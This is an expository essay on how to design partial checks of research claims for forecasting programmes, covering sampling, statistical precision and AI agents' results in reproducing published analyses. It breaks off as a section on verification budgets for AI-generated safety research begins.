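Forecasters need to know exactly how the verdict will be reached, including the planned sample size. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) notes that the standard criterion is closely related to statistical power. A replication team can therefore make success more likely for a true claim by recruiting more people. To compare fields, the paper assumes that every replication has the same sample size as the original study. An organiser could adopt the same convention, though small original studies would then get weak checks, or could announce a sample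 size for each claim.

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* found a clear definition of "reproducibility" in only 23 of 49 papers that reported or planned large projects. Even a precise definition may not be enough to settle a forecast if the data or code can change. Some of the teams working on *Psychological Science* papers found files that authors seemed to have altered after publication, so an organiser who pays forecasters based on reproductions should save a copy of the data and code before forecasting opens.

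## How many claims to check

An organiser with money for 200 checks could draw them from 2,000 claims or from 200,000. Precision would be about the same, since it depends mainly on the number of checks. But the choice would greatly change forecasters' incentive to read each paper, which depends on the fraction of claims checked and the pay attached to a check.

The table uses the earlier example of a forecaster who needs $5 to read a paper carefully, and whose belief moves by 20 points after reading. The organiser pays the forecaster for improving on a 50% guess, at the lowest rate that makes reading worthwhile.

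| | 200 checks among 2,000 claims | 200 checks among 200,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% margin of error on the share that hold up, if it is near half | ±6.6 points | ±6.9 points |
| Result of a 70% forecast on a checked claim | +$200 or −$300 | +$20,000 or −$30,000 |
| Average cost of one careful reader for every claim | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Chance that a forecaster with 100 claims sees none resolved | under 0.01% | 90% |

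The total number of claims, N, affects the margin of error only through the factor √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of checks. This factor is 0.95 for the smaller set and almost 1 for the larger. It matters only when the organiser checks a large share of the claims. Checking half of them, for example, shrinks the margin by 29%.

A programme could therefore grow from 2,000 claims to 200,000 and still estimate the overall replication rate with the same number of checks. But it would have to pay forecasters for 100 times as much reading, and the bets used to pay them would be so large that few would accept them.

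### Estimating the share of sound claims

If a share p of n randomly chosen claims hold up, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The standard error is largest when p is 0.5, so an organiser who doesn't know the answer in advance can plan for that case. A margin of ±10 points then takes about 100 checks, ±5 points takes 385, and ±1 point takes 9,600.

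For SCORE's 164 papers, the formula gives a margin of ±7.7 points. The published interval was narrower, about 44% to 55%, probably because many papers contributed more than one result. Van Aert and colleagues count 274 replicated effects, and 274 independent checks would give ±5.9 points. But effects from the same paper often share data and methods, so a second effect usually adds less information than one from a new paper.

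Comparing two groups takes more checks, because the errors in both estimates add up. SCORE completed replications of 58 psychology papers and 24 economics papers. If about half of each group replicated, the margin on the difference between the fields would be ±24 points. With 200 checks split equally between two fields, it would still be ±14 points.

Errors in the checks also widen the margin. Suppose 49% of 200 claims pass a check with a 20% false-failure rate and a 2.5% false-success rate. The earlier conversion formula gives an estimate of 60% for the share of true claims. The formula divides by 0.775, which widens the margin from ±6.9 to ±8.9 points. Getting back to ±6.9 would take about two-thirds more checks, even if the organiser knew the error rates exactly.

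### Putting a limit on rare failures

An organiser who expects almost every claim to pass may want to know how common the exceptions could be. Suppose an audit for fabricated data finds none in n randomly chosen papers. If a share q of all papers had fabricated data, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the organiser can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/n.

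If 200 checks find no problems, the upper limit on the share of bad papers is 1.5%. That could mean about 30 bad papers in a set of 2,000 or about 3,000 in a set of 200,000, so a limit that is acceptable for the smaller set may be alarming for the larger one.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the audit finds one failure and 6.3/n if it finds two. Financial auditors choose sample sizes by dividing these factors by the highest failure rate they would tolerate. For a 1% limit, the organiser needs 300 checks with no failures or about 475 with at most one.

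Even a fairly sound literature will usually fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, 300 checks will turn up no failures only 22% of the time. Using the larger sample and allowing one failure raises the chance of passing to only 31%. An organiser who wants sound literatures to pass needs several times as many checks.

The rule also needs a check that rarely makes mistakes. If an audit catches only half of fabricated datasets, the limit doubles to 6/n. False failures are even more damaging. Replications with a 20% false-failure rate would fail about 40 of 200 true claims, and the organiser would have to investigate each failure before counting it.

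### Measuring the accuracy of a forecasting system

The AUC of 0.76 for both human teams in SCORE came from the 37 replications that Mody and colleagues analysed. A standard approximation for its uncertainty, due to James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, uses the AUC itself, written A, and the numbers of claims that held up (n₁) and failed (n₀):

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

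If the 37 outcomes split about evenly, the standard error of the AUC is 0.08 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.92. That is enough to show that the forecasts beat guessing, but not to distinguish a mediocre system with an AUC of 0.65 from an excellent one with 0.85.

The matching scores also don't show that the two teams were equally good. Both forecast the same claims, so some of their errors would cancel. If their AUC estimates correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference would still be about 0.08, and a comparison would miss a real gap of 0.15 about half the time.

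Halving the standard error to 0.04 takes about 150 checks. An uneven split between claims that held up and claims that failed makes the estimate less precise, because the AUC compares the two groups. With 200 checks, the standard error is 0.03 if half the claims fail, but about 0.06 if only 10 fail.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Comparing individual forecasters usually takes the most checks. The number needed is

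n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the forecasters' Brier scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from claim to claim. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is the classical formula that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, take as their starting point.

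If Δ is 0.02 and σ is 0.15, the organiser needs about 440 resolved claims. A σ of 0.15 is realistic for two people whose forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points. This is because, when their forecasts are near 50%, their scores on a claim differ by about as much as their forecasts do, and the outcome determines who scores better.

Both people must have forecast all 440 claims. If each forecaster covers a random third of the programme, any two of them share only a ninth of the resolved claims, so the organiser would have to check almost 4,000. Comparing people on different claims would take more resolved claims per person, about 1,300 for forecasts around 70%, because luck in which claims hold up no longer cancels out.

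Differences that look interesting in published projects are often far too small for the projects' samples to detect. In Holzmeister and colleagues' decision market, the prices' Brier score was 0.014 better than the survey's over 26 replications. With the same σ, confirming a difference of that size would take about 900 replications.

An organiser can use the following figures to see what a given number of checks would achieve:

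| Purpose | 50 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin on a share near half | ±14 points | ±7 points | ±3 points |
| Upper limit on failures if none appear | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Standard error of an AUC of 0.76, even split | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Smallest Brier difference detectable with 80% power | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

### Giving some claims a higher chance

A uniform draw spends most of the budget on whatever kind of claim is most common. Suppose that 400 of 2,000 claims influence medical or government decisions, and the organiser wants to know more about those:

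| Group | Claims | Checks | Selection probability | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 400 | 120 | 30% | 60 |
| Routine | 1,600 | 80 | 5% | 72 |

In total, 132 of the 200 checked claims held up, or 66%. That isn't an estimate for all 2,000, because high-stakes claims make up a fifth of the set but more than half of the sample. The organiser has to weight each result by 1/π. A high-stakes result then stands for 3.3 claims and a routine result for 20, and the estimate is

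(60 × 3.33 + 72 × 20) / 2,000 = 82%.

The same weighting gave the earlier estimate of 34% for Holzmeister and colleagues' 41 studies. It also applies to forecasters' scores, because a plain average of Brier scores over these 200 claims would mostly measure skill on high-stakes research.

The extra checks reduce the standard error for the high-stakes group from 7.9 points under a uniform draw to 4.6. The standard error for the whole set rises only from 2.7 to 2.8 points because the routine claims are fairly predictable. If both groups had the same pass rate, the 200 checks would estimate the whole set's pass rate only as precisely as 120 uniform ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's rule gives this effective number of checks as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights.

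Very small selection probabilities can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the organiser gives one claim a 0.1% chance of selection and it is selected, its weight is 1,000. In a set of 2,000 claims, that one result moves the estimated share by 50 percentage points.

### Adding forecasts to the estimate

All of these estimates ignore the forecasts on unchecked claims. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use those forecasts without assuming they are accurate. The organiser averages the forecasts on all claims, then corrects that average by the average error on the checked claims.

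Suppose forecasts average 63% across 3,000 claims. On the 100 checked claims, they average 62%, but only 49 claims hold up. The forecasts were 13 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 13 points from 63% gives an estimate that 50% of all 3,000 claims would hold up. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

With Y as the outcome (1 or 0) and f as the forecast, the variance of the estimate is

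σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N,

compared with σ²(Y)/n from the checks alone. Here N is the number of unchecked claims with forecasts. When it is large, the second term almost disappears, and forecasts save checks if Y − f varies less than Y does.

Suppose that half the claims have a 70% chance of holding up and half have a 30% chance. The table leaves out the small second term:

| Forecasts | Variance of Y − f | Checks needed to match 200 without forecasts |
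|---|---|---|
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 | 200 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.21 | 168 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.27 | 218 |

The forecasters in the last row put every claim on the correct side of 50%, but their exaggeration makes the estimate less precise than if the organiser had ignored their forecasts. Prizes based on rank encourage this kind of exaggeration, so a badly designed contest can increase the number of checks a programme needs.

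*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the forecasts by a weight λ, which the organiser estimates from the checked claims. With many unchecked claims, the best weight is the covariance of Y and f divided by the variance of f. In the last row, λ is 0.44, which shrinks each forecast's distance from the average from 45 points to 20, as if the forecasters had reported 70% and 30%. The number of checks needed falls back to 168.

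Chen, Guo and Li give a rule of thumb that the best weight reduces the number of checks needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. An R² of 0.5 reduces the number by about half, and 0.9 by about 90%.

Forecasts of replication are much less accurate than that. Markets have been right about 73% of the time. If half the claims replicate and mistakes are equally common in both directions, that accuracy implies a correlation of 0.46 and an R² of 0.21. The organiser would then need 158 checks instead of 200. Holzmeister and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51, which implies 26% fewer checks, but their focus on extreme prices tends to raise the correlation.

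Collecting forecasts on more claims adds little once forecasts far outnumber checks. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives figures for a survey of 1,000 people with an R² of 0.60. Predictions for 10,000 people make the survey as precise as one of 2,174, and predictions for 100,000 raise this only to 2,463. No number of predictions can raise it above 2,500. For 200 checks and an R² of 0.21, the limit is equivalent to 254 checks.

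The method can also help compare forecasters. The organiser would use the crowd's forecast to predict the difference between two people's scores on each unchecked claim. If those predictions correlated at 0.46 with the real differences, the number of claims to check in the earlier example would fall from 440 to about 350.

### When forecasts save little

A forecaster can be right most of the time and still save few checks. Suppose 90% of claims hold up, and a forecaster passes 95% of the sound ones and flags 45% of the unsound ones. The forecaster is right 90% of the time, but R² is only 0.18. If half the claims held up and the forecaster were right about 90% of each kind, R² would be 0.64.

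Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of checks by more than 1/(1 − R²). They also show that the gain is at most twofold when a judge's accuracy is no higher than the success rate of what it judges. So if 90% of research claims hold up and forecasters are right at most 90% of the time, forecasts can at best halve the number of checks needed.

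Dorner and colleagues studied language models that grade other models. In that setting, the limit applies if the model being graded is at least as good as its judge. On two common benchmarks, the possible gain stayed below twofold except when leading models judged a much weaker one. A forecaster could exceed the limit by being much better at spotting false claims than researchers are at avoiding them.

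With few checks, using forecasts can make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals", but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that this guarantee holds only for large samples. The organiser has to estimate λ from the same few checks, and an error in λ adds noise. For normally distributed data, the forecasts help only if their correlation with the outcomes is above

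1/√(n − 2).

The threshold correlation is 0.32 for 12 checks, 0.17 for 37 and 0.07 for 200. These are only rough guides because replication outcomes are yes or no. A correlation of 0.46 is above all three thresholds, but the first round of the Hong Kong project had a correlation of 0.08 on 12 studies, so the forecasts would probably have done harm in that round.

Mani and colleagues also find that estimating λ and the margin of error from the same checks tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the checks in half and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this. It also raises the threshold to about 0.25 for 37 checks.

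The forecasts must not depend on the results of the checks. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training a prediction model on the same data used for the estimate makes the model's errors look too small. Partial resolution avoids this problem if forecasting closes before any checks begin. The problem returns if the organiser uses the same checked claims both to choose the best way of combining forecasts and to correct the average.

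### Checking where forecasts are unsure

Forecasts can also guide the draw. In active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced, claims with uncertain forecasts have a higher chance of a check. The estimate is the average over all N claims of

f + (Y − f)/π for a checked claim, and f for an unchecked one.

When each claim has its own independent draw, the variance is

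[σ²(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)] / N.

The second part is large if a claim with a small chance of selection has a forecast far from the outcome. To keep it small, each claim's chance of selection, π, should be proportional to the typical size of its forecast's error. If the forecast f is an accurate probability, that size is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.50 for a forecast of 50%, 0.46 for 70% and 0.10 for 99%.

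Claims forecast at 70% should be checked almost as often as claims forecast at 50%. If nearly all forecasts lie between 30% and 70%, sampling the uncertain claims more often saves almost no checks. It is much more useful when forecasters are nearly certain about most claims. Zrnic and Candès report saving more than 80% of the checks an ordinary random sample would need, in tests using data from opinion polls, a census and protein research.

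Suppose forecasters give 1,800 claims a 99% chance and 200 claims a 50% chance. The table shows standard errors for 200 checks, with a fixed number drawn from each group in the last two rows:

| Design | If the forecasts are right | If the "99%" claims hold up only 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw, no forecasts | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Uniform draw, with forecasts | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
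| 72 checks on uncertain claims, 128 on the rest | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 46 checks on uncertain claims, 154 on the rest | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |

Overconfident forecasts don't do much harm when claims are drawn uniformly, but they do when they also determine which claims are checked. The design in the last row is halfway between uniform and active, and it keeps most of the active design's gain while avoiding the loss from overconfidence.

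Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, turn this mixture into a general method that estimates from data how far to move towards the uniform draw. In large samples, it does at least as well as either design alone. They tested it on a post-election survey, using a model trained on too little data to estimate its own errors reliably. Active sampling did worse than a uniform draw, and the mixture did better than both.

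*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) goes further, with a method that learns how the chance of a check should rise with uncertainty and adapts the draw to the question. To compare how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40, the method takes account of how each X-ray would affect the comparison as well as how uncertain its diagnosis is. The resulting estimate was as precise as one from a uniform sample nearly three times as large. An organiser comparing fields could similarly check extra claims from a small field with unreliable forecasts.

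If paid forecasters' reports determine the selection probabilities, the programme becomes a decision market and has the same incentive problems. Inverse-probability payment would multiply scores by 2.8 on the uncertain claims in the table's active design and by 14 on the others. The organiser could avoid this by basing the probabilities on information that forecasters can't change, such as the original p-values.

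### One check each or several

The same 200 checks could cover 200 claims once or 50 claims four times. Suppose that half the claims are true, and that a true claim passes a check 80% of the time and a false one 2.5% of the time. The standard error of the overall pass rate is then:

| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 claims, one check each | 3.5 points |
| 100 claims, two checks each | 4.4 points |
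| 50 claims, four checks each | 5.9 points |

Rechecking a claim reduces only the noise in that claim's verdict, while checking a new claim also reduces the uncertainty from which claims were sampled. Covering twice as many claims also doubles π, which halves the payment needed to make reading worthwhile.

Experiments on human ratings mostly favor spreading ratings across more items over rating fewer items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating n documents once each gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) finds that spreading a fixed number of labels across items did better than concentrating them, for all 15 label budgets tested. In one of its datasets, the first extra label on an item reduced prediction error by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale and the second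 by 0.22.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reach a different answer. They simulated comparisons between two AI models using data on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. The smallest budget that gave a reliable comparison almost always included more than 10 ratings per item, but was often below 1,000 ratings in total. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more ratings per item and finds that differences between raters increase the total budget needed.

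The disagreement is partly about what a rating measures. People reasonably differ over whether a comment is toxic, so the spread of their answers is part of what researchers want to measure. Pandita and colleagues found that extra ratings helped most with measures that compare the whole spread. Robustness tests are similar when the forecast is about whether most analysts would reach the original conclusion, because one analyst can't settle that. A forecast about a single planned replication needs only that replication.

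Repeated checks are also useful when someone has to act on a particular claim. Requiring two passes out of three reduces the chance of rejecting a true claim from 20% to 10%. With the error rates above, it is cheaper to repeat only the checks that fail and accept a claim that passes on either attempt:

| Rule | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Average checks per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
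| One check | 20% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Two passes out of three | 10% | 0.2% | up to 3 |
| Repeat failures once | 4% | 5% | 1.6 |

Repeating only failures works here because false successes are rare, but it also changes what a pass means, so the organiser has to announce the rule before forecasting opens. These figures assume that errors are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) finds that repeated verdicts from AI judges add little when their errors are correlated.

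A second check can also be worth the money when preparing a claim is expensive. With the same error rates, checking every claim twice gives a more precise pass rate than spending the same budget on checking more claims once, but only if preparing a claim costs more than about 3.3 times as much as each check. Rerunning code after weeks spent finding the data could meet that condition, but a replication that recruits new participants each time probably would not.

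## Automated forecasts and automated replication

AI systems could make partial resolution cheaper by forecasting whether claims will hold up or by doing some of the checks. So far they have been much better at rerunning published analyses than at predicting which findings will replicate.

### Matching the experts without predicting the results

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) reported promising early results in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*. Their statistical model correctly predicted 71% of replication results in a preregistered test, with an AUC of 0.73. Useful predictors included the original study's sample size and effect size, and whether the finding was a simple effect or an interaction between two variables.

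Researchers in the SCORE programme then built three more elaborate systems to predict how human experts would rate a claim. The methods included simulated prediction markets, models based on features of each paper, networks of linked facts, and software that maps the structure of a paper's argument. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems' scores matched the distribution of expert ratings modestly well but did not separate the claims that replicated from those that did not.

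A system can match the distribution of experts' ratings without using any information about the claims. If experts give half of the claims 70% and the other half 40%, a system that assigns those two numbers at random would match the distribution perfectly, but its AUC would be 0.5. SCORE's human forecasters had an AUC of 0.76, so they seem to have noticed something that the systems' forecasts didn't reflect, though few replications were available to test either.

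### A public contest in three rounds

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest for automated forecasts of replication, and its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. Teams received hundreds of earlier replication results as training data, then the text of 132 new claims with details of each article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method and submit up to three sets of forecasts.

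Every team beat random numbers, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33. No team beat the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Results improved in round 2 and then slipped:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
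| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

For round 2, the organisers released the results for the 132 round 1 claims, which came from the same programme as the new claims. That may explain much of the improvement, but seven new teams also joined, and returning teams had time to improve their methods. The Center's announcements give scores without describing the best entries, so it is unclear which change mattered. The Center planned to publish a fuller analysis in the fall of 2026.

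The claims in round 3 came from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates in earlier rounds. But forecasts that are all 10 points too high add only 0.01 (0.1²) to the Brier score, too little to explain the worst results. Teams were also overconfident about the claims they rated highest. Since prizes went to the top three teams and only 41 claims counted, some teams may have exaggerated their forecasts deliberately, though the results can't show this.

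The gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims makes the forecasts look more useful than they are. If the claims in the middle three-fifths were all equally likely to replicate, perfectly calibrated forecasts with these gaps would score about 0.23 in round 2 and 0.24 in round 3. The gaps are also uncertain, because a fifth of 41 claims is only about eight and the figures use each team's best set of forecasts, which the organisers could identify only once they had the results.

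The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a workable way to evaluate research. Calibrated forecasts that score 0.20 would reduce the number of checks needed to estimate an overall replication rate by about a fifth, roughly the same reduction that human markets with 73% accuracy could achieve.

A simple rule based on p-values might already come close. In the four early replication projects, 74% of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Forecasting those rates would have scored just under 0.20, although they were known only in hindsight. The rule might do worse on SCORE's claims, because a large survey can produce a tiny p-value for a trivial effect. It would still be a more demanding baseline than answering 50% every time.

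### Mixing human and artificial traders

In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and software could forecast better together. They trained artificial traders on the results of 402 replications, 89 of them from SCORE, and held back 30 other SCORE results for the test.

Each artificial trader started from one earlier study. It bought shares only when a new claim was similar enough to that study on 41 features, such as statistics, authors and journal. It bought "will replicate" shares if the earlier study had replicated and "will not replicate" shares if it hadn't. During training, traders that made money survived and produced slightly altered copies. The markets ran in April 2023, and the traders were much simpler programs than today's language models.

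The 97 human participants were researchers, most of whom seem to have traded in more than one field. Each event covered five claims from one field and lasted 12 hours. Participants received $40 for taking part and $25 to trade with in each of the five markets. After trading closed, the organisers revealed which of the five markets they had randomly chosen for payout, and participants who had made at least three trades kept their final balance in that market.

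The random draw saved prize money but didn't reduce the number of replications, since the organisers already had all 30 results. It also cut the expected reward for reading a paper carefully to a fifth of what it would have been if every market had paid out.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or beat the purely artificial ones in most fields. The published prices support a less favourable reading. Only economics, sociology and psychology had markets with human traders alone, so the table gives those 15 claims separately. The Brier scores are calculated from the final prices:

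| | Artificial traders | Mixed | Humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 30 claims | 17 | 16 | |
| Brier score, all 30 claims | 0.249 | 0.246 | |
| Correct, 15 claims | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Brier score, 15 claims | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

None of these markets did clearly better than answering 50% every time. According to a review on PREreview, the artificial market predicted success for all 30 claims, at prices between about 62% and 76%. It was right about the 17 that replicated. Also according to the review, the paper lists one human-only market as predicting success although its price was 23%. The table above classifies that market by its price.

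The favourable conclusion relies on the average distance between price and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The mixed markets had an average error of 0.45 and the artificial markets 0.47, but a forecaster who said 100% for every claim would have had a lower error than either, at 0.43.

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will be a better test of current models. It is due to open in December 2026, with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot, and asks for forecasts of social-science trials that are still under way. Entrants receive each trial's analysis plan. The organisers will drop any study whose results are shared before forecasts are due in March 2027, so models cannot do well by reproducing memorised results.

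### Rerunning code at scale

Automated checks have progressed much faster. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on CORE-Bench, where an agent installs and runs a paper's published code and answers questions about the output. The best agent completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test, and several others completed 38. However, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that CORE-Bench uses papers from a platform that favours projects that already run.

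Agents also do well on a broader set of papers when the data and code are accessible. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) applied an AI-assisted workflow to 384 political-science studies and compared the results with the estimates in the studies' regression tables. Of the 251 studies with accessible data and code, 237 (94%) were fully reproducible.

The largest project is in economics. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that authors publish with their articles, from five leading journals. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for the AI company Anthropic. The workflow reruns the original calculations, compares them with the published numbers and checks for results that depend on very little data. It flagged discrepancies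 in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

That is a count of flags, not confirmed errors. A flag means a recalculated number seems to differ from the published one. The cause could be a mistake in the paper, a missing file, a different software version or an error in how the workflow interpreted the code. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a test of whether the workflow has interpreted the original analysis correctly, and they keep revising the workflow as they learn from individual cases.

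Checking whole articles also makes it likely that each will be flagged at least once. If an article reports 200 numbers and each has a 0.75% chance of being flagged as a mismatch, rightly or wrongly, then 78% of such articles would have at least one flag. This may partly explain why the economics workflow flagged most articles, while most papers passed the political-science workflow, which compared only estimates in regression tables.

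Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on a smaller review of the same five journals, covering 100 randomly chosen articles accepted in 2026. Several AI models examined the articles, and a human reviewer checked the results for serious errors. The review produced 4,158 issues, about 42 per article, but only one article in ten had a grave error.

An organiser shouldn't settle bets on discrepancy flags alone. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) treats a discrepancy report as a starting point for discussion with the authors, partly because its system can't explain why numbers differ. Reported successes also need some caution, since an agent may reach the published number by trial and error instead of following the original study's method.

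Some results reproduce perfectly but are still fragile, which rerunning the original code would not reveal. Schwartz and colleagues looked for fragile results in 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

Agents' confidence ratings are little help in deciding which of their verdicts to trust. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how sure they were after each attempt. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but rated their confidence at 32% on average, and the ratings were no better than guessing at identifying failures.

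Working with an agent saves people time. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working alone took 2.1 times as long as people with an agent. Five of the 25 solo attempts reached the three-hour limit, so the real difference was probably larger. The experiment had no verified answers, so it couldn't show whether the faster work was as accurate. Accuracy is a concern because, in a study of earlier models by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, AI help gave human teams no measurable advantage, and teams with it detected fewer major errors.

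### Reproducing machine-learning papers

Machine learning should suit automated checking because most of its experiments run entirely on computers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers without the authors' code.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, provide more recent figures for a different set of papers. They took 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and chose one central result from each, along with the margin within which an agent had to match it. A separate AI model graded the logs and output files instead of relying on the agent's report. Success depended heavily on what the authors had released:

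| Released by the authors | Share of verified NeurIPS papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 15% |

A run cost $12.21 on average, but most runs failed, so the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. The four agents seldom ran out of computing time, and failed runs used only 29% of their allowance on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

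These rates probably understate what the best AI systems can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, required an agent to record evidence for every claim it tried to reproduce. A summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, reports that 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 of their targets. Four papers are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result suggests that better record-keeping could prevent some failures.

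A failed run is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of the RECLAIM runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the margin. With no human reproductions for comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't distinguish the agents' errors from random variation between runs or errors in the papers.

An unreliable check can still be useful if it is cheap. Suppose half of a set of papers are reproducible, and an agent succeeds on 40% of those and never passes a paper that isn't reproducible. About 20% of the papers will pass, and dividing by 0.4 gives the correct estimate of 50%. The organiser needs four times as many checks as with a perfect method to get the same precision, but at $12.21 a run, four checks cost only about $49. The hard part is estimating the agent's success rate, which requires a sample of papers that people have checked thoroughly.

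In a larger experiment, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* invited participants to check papers from another major conference with coding agents and offered $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the reported refutations.

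### What cheap checks leave scarce

At RECLAIM's prices, one attempt on each of 3,000 claims would cost about $37,000. Each attempt costs less than paying three people $5 each to read the paper. If the code and data are available and the only question is whether the numbers can be reproduced, an organiser may do better to check every claim than to buy forecasts.

Replication with new data remains slow or expensive when someone has to recruit participants or wait for events, and cheap reproductions are a poor substitute because the different checks agreed only weakly in SCORE. Automation can make replication cheap too for claims where new data accumulate anyway. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Muravyev that used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles, then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period.

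Independent reimplementation is harder than rerunning code. On CORE-Bench, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the data behind published findings. The models' effect sizes came within 0.05 of the original for 24% of the studies and within 0.20 for 50%. Human analysts in SCORE also often disagreed with the original estimates, so a mismatch may reflect a reasonable difference in method.

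An agent that saw a paper in training may already know its results, in which case its analysis isn't independent. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) asks agents to rebuild analyses from the text of social-science papers. It tests for this problem by comparing five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff with five published afterwards.

Judging what a discrepancy means may be the hardest part to automate. Cowen's excerpt describes an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda on theory papers, in which AI made it easier to test a suspected flaw but couldn't reliably replace people in finding one. The organisers of the ICML project likewise found that they needed people to recognise flawed assumptions and to interpret results that could be wrong because the experiments were short.

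An organiser can ask for that judgement on only a random sample of articles. If experts reviewed 100 of the 3,460 flagged economics articles, the organiser could estimate the share with real errors to within about 10 points. Experts would also need to review some of the 992 unflagged articles, because a workflow can miss errors. If they reviewed 100 of those and found no serious problems, the organiser could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged articles had any. Forecasters could predict the experts' verdict on every article before the draw, and earn money on the ones the experts reviewed.

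## Setting a verification budget for AI-generated safety research

AI safety research is starting to have the same problem as the flagged economics articles, because AI systems produce results faster than experts can judge them. Much of this work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Some of it is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

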